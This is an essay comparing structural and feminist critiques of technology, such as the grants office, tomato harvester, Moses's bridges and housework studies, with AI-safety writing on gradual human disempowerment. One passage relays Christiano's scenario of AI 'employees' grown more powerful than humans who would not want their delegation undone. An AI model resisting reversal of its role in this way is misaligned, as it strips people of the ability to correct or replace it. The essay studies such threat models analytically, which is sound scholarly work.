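# Structural critiques of technology and gradual disempowerment by AI: do they describe one mechanism?

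## What is being compared?

People can lose power to technical systems even though nobody sets out to take it from them. Two groups of writers have tried to explain how. Social critics, many of them feminists or scholars of technology, have studied this since the 1950s, mostly in factories, offices, homes and public works. A smaller group of AI safety researchers took it up around 2019 and asks whether humanity as a whole could lose its influence to AI.

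The history of one Dutch government office illustrates what both groups have in mind. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, followed the agency that awards student grants in the Netherlands through about thirty years of computerisation. In its early decades officials knew most of their applicants, sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing, and had wide freedom to set the amount of a grant. In the mid-1960s the agency installed computers, at first to store records and print decisions. Each later step made sense given the one before. Computerised decision letters required fixed categories of decision, and once staff had those, they knew exactly which facts to collect and could standardise the forms too. Applications were also rising, so any time saved was welcome. By the early 1980s the officials were still formally responsible for each decision,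 but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then set out the whole assessment procedure in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials.

Nobody at those desks could overrule the software any longer, but people elsewhere still could. A human reviewed the case when a student lodged a formal objection, and an administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into the algorithm. Some students probably benefited from the change. Under the old system, officials could decide that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

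Both groups of writers could use this case as an example. A social critic would ask who gained the discretion that the officials lost. Bovens and Zouridis say it went to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who choose how to turn vague terms in a statute into code. An AI safety researcher would ask what happens when software also does the work of the designers, the reviewers and the court.

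### The two literatures

The older body of work, the structural critique of technology, traces people's subordination to how technical systems and institutions are arranged rather than to the intentions of individual users. Its authors are philosophers, historians, sociologists and feminist theorists. Many belong to science and technology studies (STS), the academic field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other. They publish books with university presses and articles in journals such as *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, and a typical study follows one technology in one setting. They fear that technical arrangements settle who has power over whom, and that people then mistake the result for neutral engineering.

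An early landmark in this tradition is *La Technique* (1954), in which the French thinker Jacques Ellul described the pursuit of efficiency as a force that escapes human direction. The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined the idea of technology out of control in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Winner (1986) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that a critic can find politics in a machine without finding "conscious conspiracies or malicious intentions" behind it. Feminist technology studies took shape in the 1980s with writing such as Cynthia Cockburn's on printing works, Ruth Schwartz Cowan's on household appliances, and Donna Haraway's "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985).

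The newer body of work concerns gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, until they cannot reverse the loss. It began outside the journals with *What failure looks like*, a post on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), who described human control over the levers of power becoming less and less effective. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, a paper for the journal *Philosophical Studies* by the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), distinguished a slow accumulation of AI harms from the more familiar story of a sudden AI takeover. The phrase "gradual disempowerment" comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025).

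The losers differ between the two literatures. Structural critics usually compare groups of people with one another, such as women with men, farm workers with large growers, and disabled people with the users a designer had in mind. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in general with machines. The two groups of writers also belong to largely separate research communities. Kasirzadeh describes a "significant schism" between those who study existential risk from AI and those who study its ethical and social harms, a split that closely resembles this one.

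### Shared words, different uses

A sociotechnical system consists of machines and the people, rules, firms and habits that make them work. The French sociologist Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, illustrated the idea with his own car, which sounded an alarm until he buckled his seat belt. An engineer could also link the ignition to a sensor in the belt so that the car would not start until the driver buckled up, and Latour describes telling his mechanics to undo such a link. Engineers then designed a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes. Latour concluded that he, the car, the engineers and the police together made him obey the law, so anyone who looked for obedience in the driver or the belt alone would miss it. The Dutch grants system likewise included a statute, clerks, software and income data from the tax office.

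Delegation means handing a task or decision to a machine or to another party. Latour's example is a hinge. Without one, a person who wanted to pass through a wall would have to knock a hole in it and brick it up again afterwards, and builders have delegated that labour to the hinge. Machines also impose behaviour on their users. A door with a stiff spring, for example, will hit anyone who walks through it slowly. In AI safety, the word covers much more. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating all their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". He argued that people would eventually be unable to undo the change, because the employees would be collectively much more powerful than humans and would not want it undone. People can come to depend on a hinge, but it cannot resist being removed. Much of the difference between the two literatures is over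 whether the delegate can have aims of its own, or whether people's dependence on it is enough to make the delegation hard to undo.

The critics use "domination" to mean being subject to power that one cannot effectively check or contest. A student with a right of appeal is less dominated than a student without one, even if both receive the same grant. Kulveit and colleagues use "disempowerment" to mean being unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The two conditions often occur together, but domination, unlike disempowerment, seems to require somebody or something that holds the power.

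AI alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people want from it. Kulveit and colleagues extend the term to whole economies, cultures and states, which are aligned to the degree that they satisfy what humans want, individually or collectively. They explicitly set aside whether those systems are just. A structural critic would find that omission odd, since an economy can give most people much of what they want and still keep some people permanently at the bottom.

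An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as one only if humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic means of restoring it. This could happen even if people were alive and prosperous. Delegation alone is not enough, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The Dutch agency falls well short of this standard. Its managers reorganised it again in about 1996, after numerous complaints from students, which shows that people could still alter the system, although the change did not bring the old officials back.

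### What would make it one mechanism?

Social scientists use "mechanism" loosely. The sociologist Mayntz (2003), in *Mechanisms in the Analysis of Macro-Social Phenomena*, cites a list of 24 definitions by 21 authors and calls even that list incomplete. She proposes defining a mechanism as a recurrent process that links specified initial conditions to a specific outcome. Social mechanisms run through actors and institutions and may contain feedback loops. To identify one, a researcher has to spell out the intermediate steps, because a label that alludes to an unspecified process explains no more than a correlation would.

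Mayntz also gives a test for whether two cases involve the same mechanism. Their starting conditions and outcomes may differ, but their causal structure, meaning the sequence of steps, must be the same.

*Social Mechanisms*, a handbook chapter by the philosopher Ylikoski, gives a reason to take the test seriously. Names such as "the invisible hand" or "cumulative advantage" refer to a kind of result that several mechanisms may produce, separately or together. Someone who has only the name can easily feel that they have an explanation. The names "gradual disempowerment" and "structural domination" could mislead in the same way.

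Ylikoski uses a diagram by the sociologist James Coleman to show which links a full explanation needs. Social conditions alter people's beliefs, incentives or opportunities; people act on these; and their actions combine into a new social condition. Researchers have the most trouble with the last link, because the combined result can be very different from the individual actions. In a well-known model by the economist Thomas Schelling, residents who do not favour segregation can still end up in a highly segregated neighbourhood. Writers in both literatures rely on this link whenever they claim that harmless-looking choices add up to a loss of power, so they need to explain how those choices combine.

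The grants office example shows how the test can separate processes that look alike. Bovens and Zouridis describe officials losing discretion through rules. Managers automate one step, which forces them to standardise the steps before it. Officials then have less latitude, and their remaining work is easier to automate. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a second route, through the loss of skill, in government around 2049, after the arrival of AI with general human-level abilities. In its account, institutions come to treat human deliberation as a wasteful delay, hand more decisions to AI, and so let human capacity wither. People then can no longer contest the decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible.

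Either route could end with staff who cannot overrule the software, and an office might well follow both at once, but by Mayntz's standard they are still two mechanisms. A ministry can reverse the first by rewriting its rules and code. If the second is complete, the ministry may have nobody left who is competent to do that. The evidence is also unequal, because Bovens and Zouridis reconstructed past events, whereas the causal chain that runs through lost skill is, in this paper, a forecast.

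The two literatures could resemble each other without describing the same mechanism, so we need to compare the steps each describes. Unease about losing control doesn't identify a mechanism, since people have felt it about printing presses and central banks too. Metaphors don't identify one either. Kasirzadeh compares slowly accumulating AI risks to water heating around a frog, but this image conveys slowness and inattention, and would also suit the decline of a pension fund. Even within AI safety, it fits accounts with different mechanisms. In Kasirzadeh's account, a triggering event causes a weakened society to collapse, while Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose their influence without any trigger, even during an economic boom.

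A common opponent can mislead in the same way. Winner denies that harmful technology requires a plot, and *What failure looks like* opens by setting aside the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. Two writers can agree that harm doesn't require a villain and still disagree about what causes it. One side may also hold a view that the other opposes. Much of STS defines itself against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accuses both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. of this determinism, arguing that their scenarios leave out most of the conflict and organised resistance that new technologies provoke.

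The answer matters for research on AI risk, which has little historical evidence about its own subject. Ylikoski points out that researchers in different fields can share mechanism schemes, abstract descriptions of a process that they each fill in for particular cases. If structural critics and AI safety researchers are using the same scheme, then half a century of studies of offices, farms and kitchens is relevant to AI risk. Jedlička makes a weaker claim that doesn't require a perfect match: knowledge of how people have lived with earlier technologies can inform at least part of what we expect of AI.

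Remedies might carry over too. The Dutch students had an objections desk and a court, and someone worried about automated government could study how well those worked. But whether a remedy works depends on the mechanism causing the problem. Giving excluded groups a place among the designers is sensible if designers hold the power that others have lost, but it achieves little if the designers are losing that power too.

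Even if the mechanisms matched perfectly, evidence for the structural critiques would support only part of the disempowerment hypothesis. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step on a path to catastrophe needs its own support, and that support for one step does not automatically extend to the whole path. Studies of offices and factories can show how delegation wears away human control, but they provide much less evidence about whether that loss could spread to every institution at once and become permanent, as it would have to for the risk to be existential.

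## How can technical systems come to govern the people who use them?

The managers of the Dutch grants office took discretion away from their officials in a series of sensible steps. Critics of technology disagree about what causes such changes. Some point to the search for efficiency, others to the requirements of existing equipment, the interests of whoever pays for a design, or the way managers divide up work. All of these could operate in the same office, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

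### Selecting the most efficient means

In *La Technique*, Jacques Ellul gave the broadest explanation. He used the word "technique" for any method worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency, so a filing system counts as much as a lathe. He claimed that technique grows because people adopt the most efficient method without really choosing it. Once measurement shows that one method outperforms its rivals, no engineer or administrator can defend the others for long, and whoever signs the decision is only confirming a calculation. New methods also create problems that call for further methods, as cars led to traffic control, so the process continues without a planner.

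The argument is strongest where the alternatives are easy to compare. An agency that awards grants can count how many applications a clerk processes in a day, but it would struggle to measure the value of phoning a student to ask how things are going. If the agency bases its decisions on measurements, it will tend to drop such calls, along with anything else it can't measure.

Many philosophers of technology have since turned away from accounts on this scale. Their main complaint, as Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) describe it in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, is that Ellul and others like him treated technology as a single block and overlooked the different ways people engage with particular devices. Critics also found a contradiction in these accounts, which present technology as totally binding and then allow exceptions. The philosophers Belu and Feenberg called this an "incurable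 disease with a cure". Ellul's account of a process that drives itself is also open to the charge of technological determinism.

### From "Who governs?" to "What governs?"

Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, took Ellul's worry seriously but broke the process into steps. He had studied at Berkeley in the 1960s, when the university's leaders had come to define it as a vast mechanism for research, training and social service. He traced his interest in the subject to a December 1964 speech on the campus steps, in which a protester urged students to put their bodies on the gears of the machine and stop it.

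Winner asked what governs, whereas political scientists usually ask who governs and look for the people who get their way when decisions are made. If the operating requirements of large technical systems determine most of what an official can do, replacing the official will change very little.

Winner called one part of the process the technological imperative. A device works only under certain conditions, so people who adopt it must also supply those conditions, which often include other devices. In a later essay, he took the example of railways from the business historian Alfred Chandler. Trains needed track, stations, roundhouses and repair shops. To keep all of that working safely over long distances, companies needed managers in each area and executives above them, whether or not they had set out to build a hierarchy. These were the first administrative hierarchies in American business.

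The chain can extend well beyond engineering. Winner considered what might happen if nuclear power companies ran short of uranium and turned to plutonium, which reactors produce as a by-product. Terrorists or criminals might steal it. The state would have reasons to run background checks on workers, tap telephones, recruit informers and perhaps even impose martial law to recover a stolen batch. Each measure is a reasonable response to the danger created by the one before. This was a forecast, so it is weaker evidence than the railway example, which describes something that happened.

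Reverse adaptation is a different process, in which people adjust their ends to fit the technical means available. Winner argued that people often come to want whatever a large system is good at providing, rather than first deciding what they want and then looking for a tool. He cited a study of American executives who had grown impatient with "one man, one vote". They reasoned that democracy did not work inside a firm, and so doubted that it could work well for a nation. They were judging governments by a form of authority suited to running companies.

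The imperative changes people's surroundings, whereas reverse adaptation changes what they count as a good result. Reverse adaptation is harder to detect, because people whose wants have shifted may be satisfied. It is also harder to prove, since a researcher would need to know what people wanted before the system arrived and rule out that they simply learned something and changed their minds.

Winner's title refers to a loss of human control, which doesn't require a machine with a will of its own. People can lose control because large systems are too complex for anyone to oversee. Each participant understands and is responsible for only one part, and their adjustments combine into a direction that none of them chose. Winner wrote that even if innovation stopped tomorrow, people would still have to work out what role technology plays in their lives. He was disagreeing with many social scientists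 at the time, who thought the problem was that new technologies were arriving faster than anyone could predict their effects.

### Designs that settle a dispute

Winner's "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", first published in 1980, deals with particular devices. Winner used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people. His first thesis was that the design of a device, or the decision to install it, can settle an issue in a community in one group's favour.

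Sometimes an owner plainly intends this. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II added pneumatic moulding machines to the foundry of his reaper factory in Chicago, at an estimated cost of $500,000. He was fighting the iron moulders' union and saw the machines as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men". Unskilled workers could run them, but the castings were worse than before and cost more to make. McCormick's company abandoned the machines after three years, when the union was already gone. This episode is hard to reconcile with Ellul's account, since McCormick chose the less efficient method and got what he wanted from it.

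In other cases nobody intends any harm. Architects and engineers built steps, buses and plumbing that kept many disabled people out of public life, and Winner attributed this mostly to long neglect. He was more interested in a third kind of case, which he compared to a stacked deck of cards. In these cases, the whole process of developing technology is so biased that it regularly produces gains for some groups and losses for others.

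His main example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s onwards. Before it, crews of farm workers walked through a field three or four times, picking the tomatoes that had ripened. The harvester goes through once, cutting the plants, shaking the fruit loose and, in later models, sorting it electronically. Because the machine handles tomatoes roughly, researchers also bred harder varieties, which did not taste as good. This looks like a small case of reverse adaptation, because breeders revised their idea of a good tomato to suit a machine.

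Studies in California found that the tomato harvester saved about five to seven dollars a ton over picking by hand. But each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could recover. The number of tomato growers fell from roughly 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the total crop increased substantially. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

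These figures fit Winner's argument well, but the estimate of lost jobs is more direct evidence than the count of growers. The estimate refers specifically to mechanisation, while the count is a before-and-after comparison, and some of those farms might have closed anyway. Neither figure shows whether a cheaper, smaller harvester was feasible. Winner's thesis is about choices, so it is more persuasive if the designers had a real alternative.

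He distinguished a society's choice of whether to adopt a technology at all from its later choices about particular features. The electronic sorters, for instance, came after the basic harvester and further altered the balance of wealth and power in Californian farming. People have the most freedom when they first introduce a system. After that they invest money in it, build other equipment around it and get used to it, and the original flexibility disappears for all practical purposes. An arrangement that has become very hard to reverse in this way is said to be locked in.

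### The dispute over Robert Moses's bridges

The essay's most famous example, the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways, is its most doubtful. Robert Moses directed the building of many of New York's roads, parks and bridges from the 1920s onwards. Some two hundred overpasses cross his Long Island parkways, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner, following Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, wrote that Moses had ordered them low to keep out twelve-foot buses. This would make it harder for poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by public transport, to reach the public park at Jones Beach.

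Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two interviews by Caro and found no earlier source. Caro interviewed Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and Lee Koppelman, a planner who had measured some bridges with a yardstick and drawn his own conclusion about the motive. Joerges also noted that people could reach the beaches by railway or by Long Island's dense network of ordinary roads. Most importantly, American parkways were generally closed to buses and lorries, and he knew of only one exception, near Washington. On his account, Moses had no bus traffic to block, and higher bridges would have cost a great deal for no purpose.

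Joerges called Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and accepted that Moses had vetoed a branch railway to Jones Beach, though he thought historians could disagree about why.

In the same issue, Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, refused to call either version correct. They treated the story as an urban legend that people will keep retelling and nobody will ever settle. They had also talked with the editor about publishing a bus timetable alone as a refutation, and they printed it at the end of the article. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, replied that he had never claimed to have the definitive version either, and that Moses's intentions were not central to his argument.

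Later measurements partly support the story. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, had long doubted it, as he explained in Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*. He then compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the clearances were substantially lower on the Southern State. That fits Shapiro's recollection and weakens the suggestion that Moses only did what every parks commissioner did. It doesn't establish a motive, because Moses took great care to fit each bridge to its surroundings and may have liked low bridges for their looks.

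If the story is wrong, Winner loses an example of deliberate exclusion, but McCormick's foundry can take its place. Cases that don't depend on intent, such as the harvester, are unaffected. The bridges would still show that structures can be harder to change than rules, since a parks commission can repeal a ban on buses in an afternoon but would need years and a large budget to raise two hundred overpasses.

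Joerges's deeper objection, though, applies to every case. He argued that control depends on who has the right to use a thing, and rarely on its physical form, and that people can contest and change such rights. This is somewhat plausible for the harvester too. Its price would have mattered less if small growers could have shared machines, or if a public body had helped them buy one. But Joerges goes too far if he means that form hardly matters. The harvester's size and cost determined how much help a small grower would have needed, which affected how likely anyone was to provide it.

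Longo and Coeckelbergh also argue that Winner's readers have concentrated on single objects with fixed effects and neglected his later work on how technologies become part of everyday life. Unlike a bridge, which stays the same height for decades, a social media algorithm is constantly recalibrated, so anyone who looks for its politics in a finished design will miss much of how it works.

### Systems that call for a chain of command

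Winner's second, more ambitious thesis is that some technologies require particular forms of authority, or at least fit much better with some forms than with others.

Friedrich Engels made the strong version of this argument in 1872, against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority. He supposed that the revolution had succeeded and the workers owned the cotton mills. The steam engine would still set the pace, and thread would still pass through a series of operations in different rooms. Everyone would have to turn up at fixed hours and follow instructions, or production would stop. Engels concluded that the machinery of a large factory was more despotic than the small capitalists had ever been. Marx was more hopeful in *Capital*. He thought modern industry made the old division of labour technically unnecessary, and that capitalists kept it going.

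Winner thought the strong version was clearly true of the atom bomb, because no government, whatever its constitution, could safely leave such a weapon to anything but a strict chain of command. He was more careful about other cases. Supporters of solar power said only that it was compatible with democracy, because communities could run small installations themselves. Chandler had shown that the traditional family firm could not manage most large systems, such as railways and factories. This leaves open whether a large organisation run by its workers could. Winner mentioned worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia and assembly teams in Sweden as possible evidence that it could, but he did not settle the question.

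He did notice that when somebody proposes more democracy at work, a common answer is "Fine, but that's no way to run a railroad". The speaker may be right about the railroad. But if managers can dismiss any appeal to liberty or equality this way, the technical system has come to govern what people accept as a good reason. This can happen even when the claim of necessity is false, as long as nobody tests it.

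### Work divided into prescribed steps

Engels described the obedience required of workers inside a mill. The Canadian metallurgist Franklin (1990), in *The Real World of Technology*, was more concerned with how such work changes people over time. She used "technology" to mean a way of doing something, including how people organise the work, and she distinguished two kinds.

In a holistic technology, one person controls the work from beginning to end. A potter decides how thick to make the wall of a pot while shaping it, and a cook decides when the roast is done. Holistic workers may still specialise by product, so one potter might make everyday pots while another makes pots for religious rites. A prescriptive technology divides the work by process instead. Somebody breaks the job into steps, and each worker needs only the skill for one of them.

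Roman potteries used prescriptive technology to mass-produce tableware to very close tolerances, so it does not depend on modern machines. New equipment also does not always control the people who use it. Franklin pointed out that a word processor on its own simply makes typing easier, but if an employer links several into a system, managers can time the typists, split up their assignments and monitor how they interact. She thought most modern technological changes were of this controlling kind.

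Dividing work in this way takes decisions away from the people doing it. The person doing the third step has to produce something that fits the fourth, so a change that would be a welcome improvement in a craft workshop becomes a fault. Only the person who planned the sequence can see how the parts fit together. Control therefore moves to "the organizer, the boss or manager", in Franklin's words as quoted in the blog post *holistic technology*. She called prescriptive technologies "designs for compliance".

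The training happens through repetition, as workers do well by following the specification and get into trouble by departing from it. Franklin argued that after enough years of this, they accept that there is only one way of doing "it", and Watershed Sentinel's *Not Just Gizmos* quotes her calling the harm an "enormous social mortgage". According to Peace Magazine's *Ursula Franklin (1921-2016)*, she worried most about prescriptive methods spreading into education and care, where the work needs to adapt to the person. The Dutch grants office adopted prescriptive methods when clerks replaced officials who had handled whole cases.

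Franklin's argument explains well why people comply at work, but it is less convincing about the rest of their lives. She speculated that China's bureaucracy grew out of its early use of prescriptive production, but a single case of the two occurring together does not show that one caused the other. American car workers of the 1930s, for example, did some of the most strictly divided work in the world and still built powerful unions, which suggests that people can follow instructions all day without coming to believe that those giving them are right.

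### Does the drift serve anyone?

Ellul, Engels and Franklin disagree about whether anybody benefits when people lose control to technical systems. For Ellul, technique serves no particular class, and the technicians who seem to be in charge have to follow the same calculations as everyone else. Engels likewise expected the mill's authority over workers to outlast private ownership. Franklin, by contrast, held that the control a worker loses goes to whoever plans the steps of the work.

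Winner is harder to classify. In 1977 he asked what governs, a question that draws attention away from who benefits. But three years later he described decades of agricultural research that had favoured large agribusiness. Longo and Coeckelbergh quote another scholar's remark that his feelings about Ellul "oscillate between love and hate".

In the harvester's case, both sides seem partly right. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, found that the machine's original developers did not want to concentrate the industry in fewer hands. A large grower who disliked the change would still have had to compete with neighbours who saved several dollars a ton by using the harvester. So the large growers gained from a process that none of them controlled individually. Their gains still mattered politically, because people who benefit from an arrangement have a reason to defend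 it. When lawyers for a group of farm workers sued the University of California for spending public money on research that helped a few private interests, the university denied the charge. It argued that accepting the charge would mean giving up all research with any potential practical use.

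## How do feminist analyses explain domination through technology?

Ellul thought that the spread of efficient methods served no class in particular. Feminist scholars, by contrast, have usually started from an existing hierarchy, most often between men and women, and asked how it survives when the machines change. They have found at least four ways technology renews it. Skilled men can keep control of new machinery. Designers and users can build their assumptions about the sexes into it. Rising standards can use up the hours a machine saves. And organisations can use information systems to sort people in ways that repeat old inequalities.

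### Keeping hold of the machines

Cynthia Cockburn, a British feminist researcher, studied skilled men in the printing trade for *Brothers* (1983). She drew on interviews with fifty craftsmen, according to the synopsis at Blackwell's. The compositors she studied set newspaper type in hot metal on Linotype machines. Computerised typesetting threatened their trade because journalists and advertising staff could type their copy straight into the system.

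In *Feminism Confronts Technology*, the sociologist Judy Wajcman (1991) recounts how the London print unions delayed new equipment for years, after which the compositors secured, to varying degrees, the sole right to use it. Their craft was technically redundant, but they kept their jobs, and unskilled women still could not enter the trade. Cockburn found that the men felt emasculated by working with paper instead of metal, at something that looked like typing, and no longer thought of it as real work.

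Wajcman describes how such control over machinery can sustain itself. When powered machines arrived in the industrial revolution, most people with technical skills were men, so men were best placed to claim the new work. Their unions kept women out, and women in the factories ended up in badly paid jobs that employers classed as unskilled. Most inventions improve on existing devices, and people learn to make such improvements by working with those devices. Women who never got that practice had little chance of designing new machines, so men designed them with men in mind.

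The label "skilled" also depends partly on bargaining. Women who assemble digital watches need dexterity, sustained attention and good hand-eye coordination, but employers do not count these as skills. Nursing takes long training and a lot of technical knowledge, but few people think of it as a technical job. Groups of workers who can defend the label get better pay, and for a long time those groups were mostly men.

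A group can even keep its position after a machine has taken over much of its skill. In the 1820s, after a three-month strike, English cotton manufacturers asked the engineer Richard Roberts to design a spinning mule that would run by itself. They hoped to replace the skilled male spinners with lower-paid women and children. The self-acting mule held down wages and strikes for a while, but the men stayed because the mill owners still relied on them to recruit and supervise their own assistants. McCormick's moulding machines, by contrast, did rid him of the union he was fighting.

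Cockburn's compositors had unusually strong unions, so her study is better evidence of what organised men could do than of what working men did in general. Their success was also insecure. Wajcman points out that employers keep looking for ways to replace expensive craftsmen, and that male workers who dominated women were themselves under an employer's control. Cockburn (2009) recalled in *On The Machinery of Dominance* that socialist feminists of the 1980s struggled to work out how capitalism and patriarchy were connected. In the printing trade the two conflicted, since an employer could save money by hiring the women whom the union kept out.

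### Gender in design and use

The new typesetting equipment came with an ordinary 44-key typewriter keyboard, whereas the Linotype keyboard had 90 keys and a different letter layout. The electronics could have handled the Linotype layout just as well, and one manufacturer, Linotype Paul, produced a board that used it. The typewriter layout suited people who could already type, most of whom were women and cheaper to employ, and it put experienced compositors at a disadvantage. Cockburn argued that understanding such choices required looking at the conflict between employers and workers, and between men and women.

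This case is stronger than Winner's tomato harvester in one respect, because a working alternative existed. It also shows that inequality between the sexes can shape a design even when the design does not favour men. Women's lower wages gave employers a reason to prefer equipment that women could operate.

Wajcman's general thesis, now usually called mutual shaping, is that technology and gender relations form each other. Her later article *Feminist theories of technology* (2009) describes technology as both a source and a consequence of gender relations. Clothing manufacture shows how this can work as a loop. Sewing had changed little since the nineteenth century, partly because cloth is floppy and fashions change, but also because manufacturers could hire skilled women cheaply and so had less reason to invest in automation. The work therefore stayed with women at sewing machines. Employers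 attributed the women's skill to natural aptitude and kept paying them as unskilled workers.

People also attach gender to machines after they have bought them. In a study of video recorders in the 1980s, Ann Gray asked women to imagine their household equipment as either pink or blue. They saw irons as pink and electric drills as blue. Video recorders were mixed, but the timer and the remote control were deep blue, because men used or controlled them. These women already operated complicated domestic machines, so technical difficulty does not explain the result. Some seem to have avoided learning to use the recorder in case it became another of their chores.

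New technology can change which women do well while the gap between men's and women's pay survives. When one set of offices introduced word processors, secretaries got through routine typing faster and kept their more varied work, while typists' work became even more repetitive. American insurance companies reorganised around computers from the late 1970s and created skilled clerical jobs for women with degrees. But those jobs offered little chance of promotion, and women without degrees were likely to find fewer openings than before. Automation also reduced the skill in professional work that men had done, and the women who took it over earned considerably less than the men had.

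Mutual shaping is hard to refute, since almost any finding can count as influence in one direction or the other. It explains most when Wajcman identifies the link, as she does with wages in the clothing industry. Her evidence about the video recorder is weaker. It shows that people come to associate machines with a gender, but doesn't show how much this affects who holds power in the home.

### Why machines did not shorten the housewife's week

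American homes acquired running water, electricity and most of the familiar appliances in the first half of the twentieth century. In *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), Joann Vanek reported that women without paid jobs still spent as much time on housework as such women had fifty years earlier. She compared diaries kept by housewives, mostly in the 1920s and 1930s, with a national survey from 1965.

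In *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, the economist Ramey (2008) reexamined the diary studies and found an average of 51.9 hours of housework a week. The average hardly differed between farms and towns, or between the 1920s and the 1950s. Several of the original researchers had noticed that women with electricity, plumbing and appliances worked as long as women without them. A 1943 study in Mississippi compared 80 white and 80 Black homemakers. Both groups averaged around 53 hours, although only two of the 39 poorest Black households had a kitchen sink.

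The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained where the savings went in *More Work for Mother* (1983), and again in an American Heritage article, *Less Work For Mother?*. Part of the answer is that the machines replaced other people's labour. The United States had one servant for every 15 households in 1900, and one for every 42 by 1950. Many families, including some poor ones, had also paid a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial laundry. Once a family owned a washing machine, the housewife's unpaid time seemed cheaper than either. General Electric advertised the vacuum cleaner in 1918 as better than a maid, because it would not quit, get drunk or ask for higher wages. But the housewife now had to push it herself.

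Standards rose as well. Families who had beaten their rugs twice a year now vacuumed them every week, and people changed their sheets and underwear more often. Cowan estimated that by the 1980s the average housewife washed about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. Housewives spent an average of 6.2 hours a week on laundry in 1964, compared with 5.8 in 1925.

Cars added a new kind of work. Grocers, bakers and doctors had once come to the house, but as more women learned to drive, businesses found they could leave the travelling to the customer. A time-use expert estimated in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours a week in the 1920s.

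Economists have called the result the "Cowan paradox", but Ramey argues that standard theory does not imply that hours must fall. In her model, a household combines appliances and labour to produce things like meals and clean clothes. The effect of cheaper appliances depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a household can replace labour with machines. Cheaper appliances shift hours from housework to paid work if the elasticity is above one, shift them towards housework if it is below one, and leave the balance unchanged if it equals one. A family that responds to a washing machine by wanting far more clean clothes will not save much time.

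The figures have been disputed. The economic historian Stanley Lebergott argued that weekly housework fell by about 42 hours between 1900 and 1966. Ramey traced this claim to two mistakes. Lebergott had used a table that included the hours of hired help and other family members, and he had treated a hypothetical example by the activist Charlotte Gilman as an observation. After adjusting for education and family size, Ramey estimated that housework fell by about six hours between 1900 and 1965, and changes in families and schooling could explain all of that fall.

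Gershuny and Harms (2016) reached a different conclusion in *Housework now takes much less time*. They recovered many of the original diaries of rural women from the National Archives and compared them with records covering 85 years in all. They found a continuing decline in cooking and cleaning, partly offset by more childcare and shopping, and attributed part of the decline to labour-saving technology. The two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them suggest. Ramey also found that women's housework fell sharply after 1965, by nine hours in the first decade alone, and that within her stable total, time shifted from cooking and mending to shopping and travel. Cowan's claim is therefore fairly secure for the total hours of full-time housewives up to the mid-1960s, but it does not hold as a general rule about household technology.

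Her argument about power rests on who did the remaining work. Nobody ordered women to wash more clothes, and the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice covers such harms, which arise from many people's ordinary conduct. But families assumed that the work belonged to the wife, so the new tasks went to her. A study by Charles Thrall found that husbands and young children helped less with the rubbish once a family had a disposal unit. That finding may not apply widely, because Ramey estimates that men's housework rose by seven hours a week between 1900 and 1965, although there is less evidence on men than on housewives.

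Cowan acknowledged that the machines removed much of the drudgery, and she believed they made it physically possible for women to hold a paid job and still run a home. Employed wives did about 35 hours of housework a week on top of their jobs. These hours do not show whether being indispensable at home gave the women any power there. The sociologist Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, revisits the dispute because people now make similar promises about using AI tools such as ChatGPT to plan and organise family life. On Cowan's account, we would watch whether families start to expect more planning, and from whom.

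### Sorting people through information

In her 1985 manifesto, Donna Haraway used the phrase "informatics of domination" for a different kind of control, an emerging order in which organisations govern people by treating them as information. Biologists were beginning to describe organisms as genetic codes, and managers to describe work as flows of data. Once people and tasks are described in a common code, an organisation can take them apart, compare them and recombine them wherever it suits. Haraway thought this order was replacing the older, more visible hierarchies of what she called white capitalist patriarchy, without making anyone freer.

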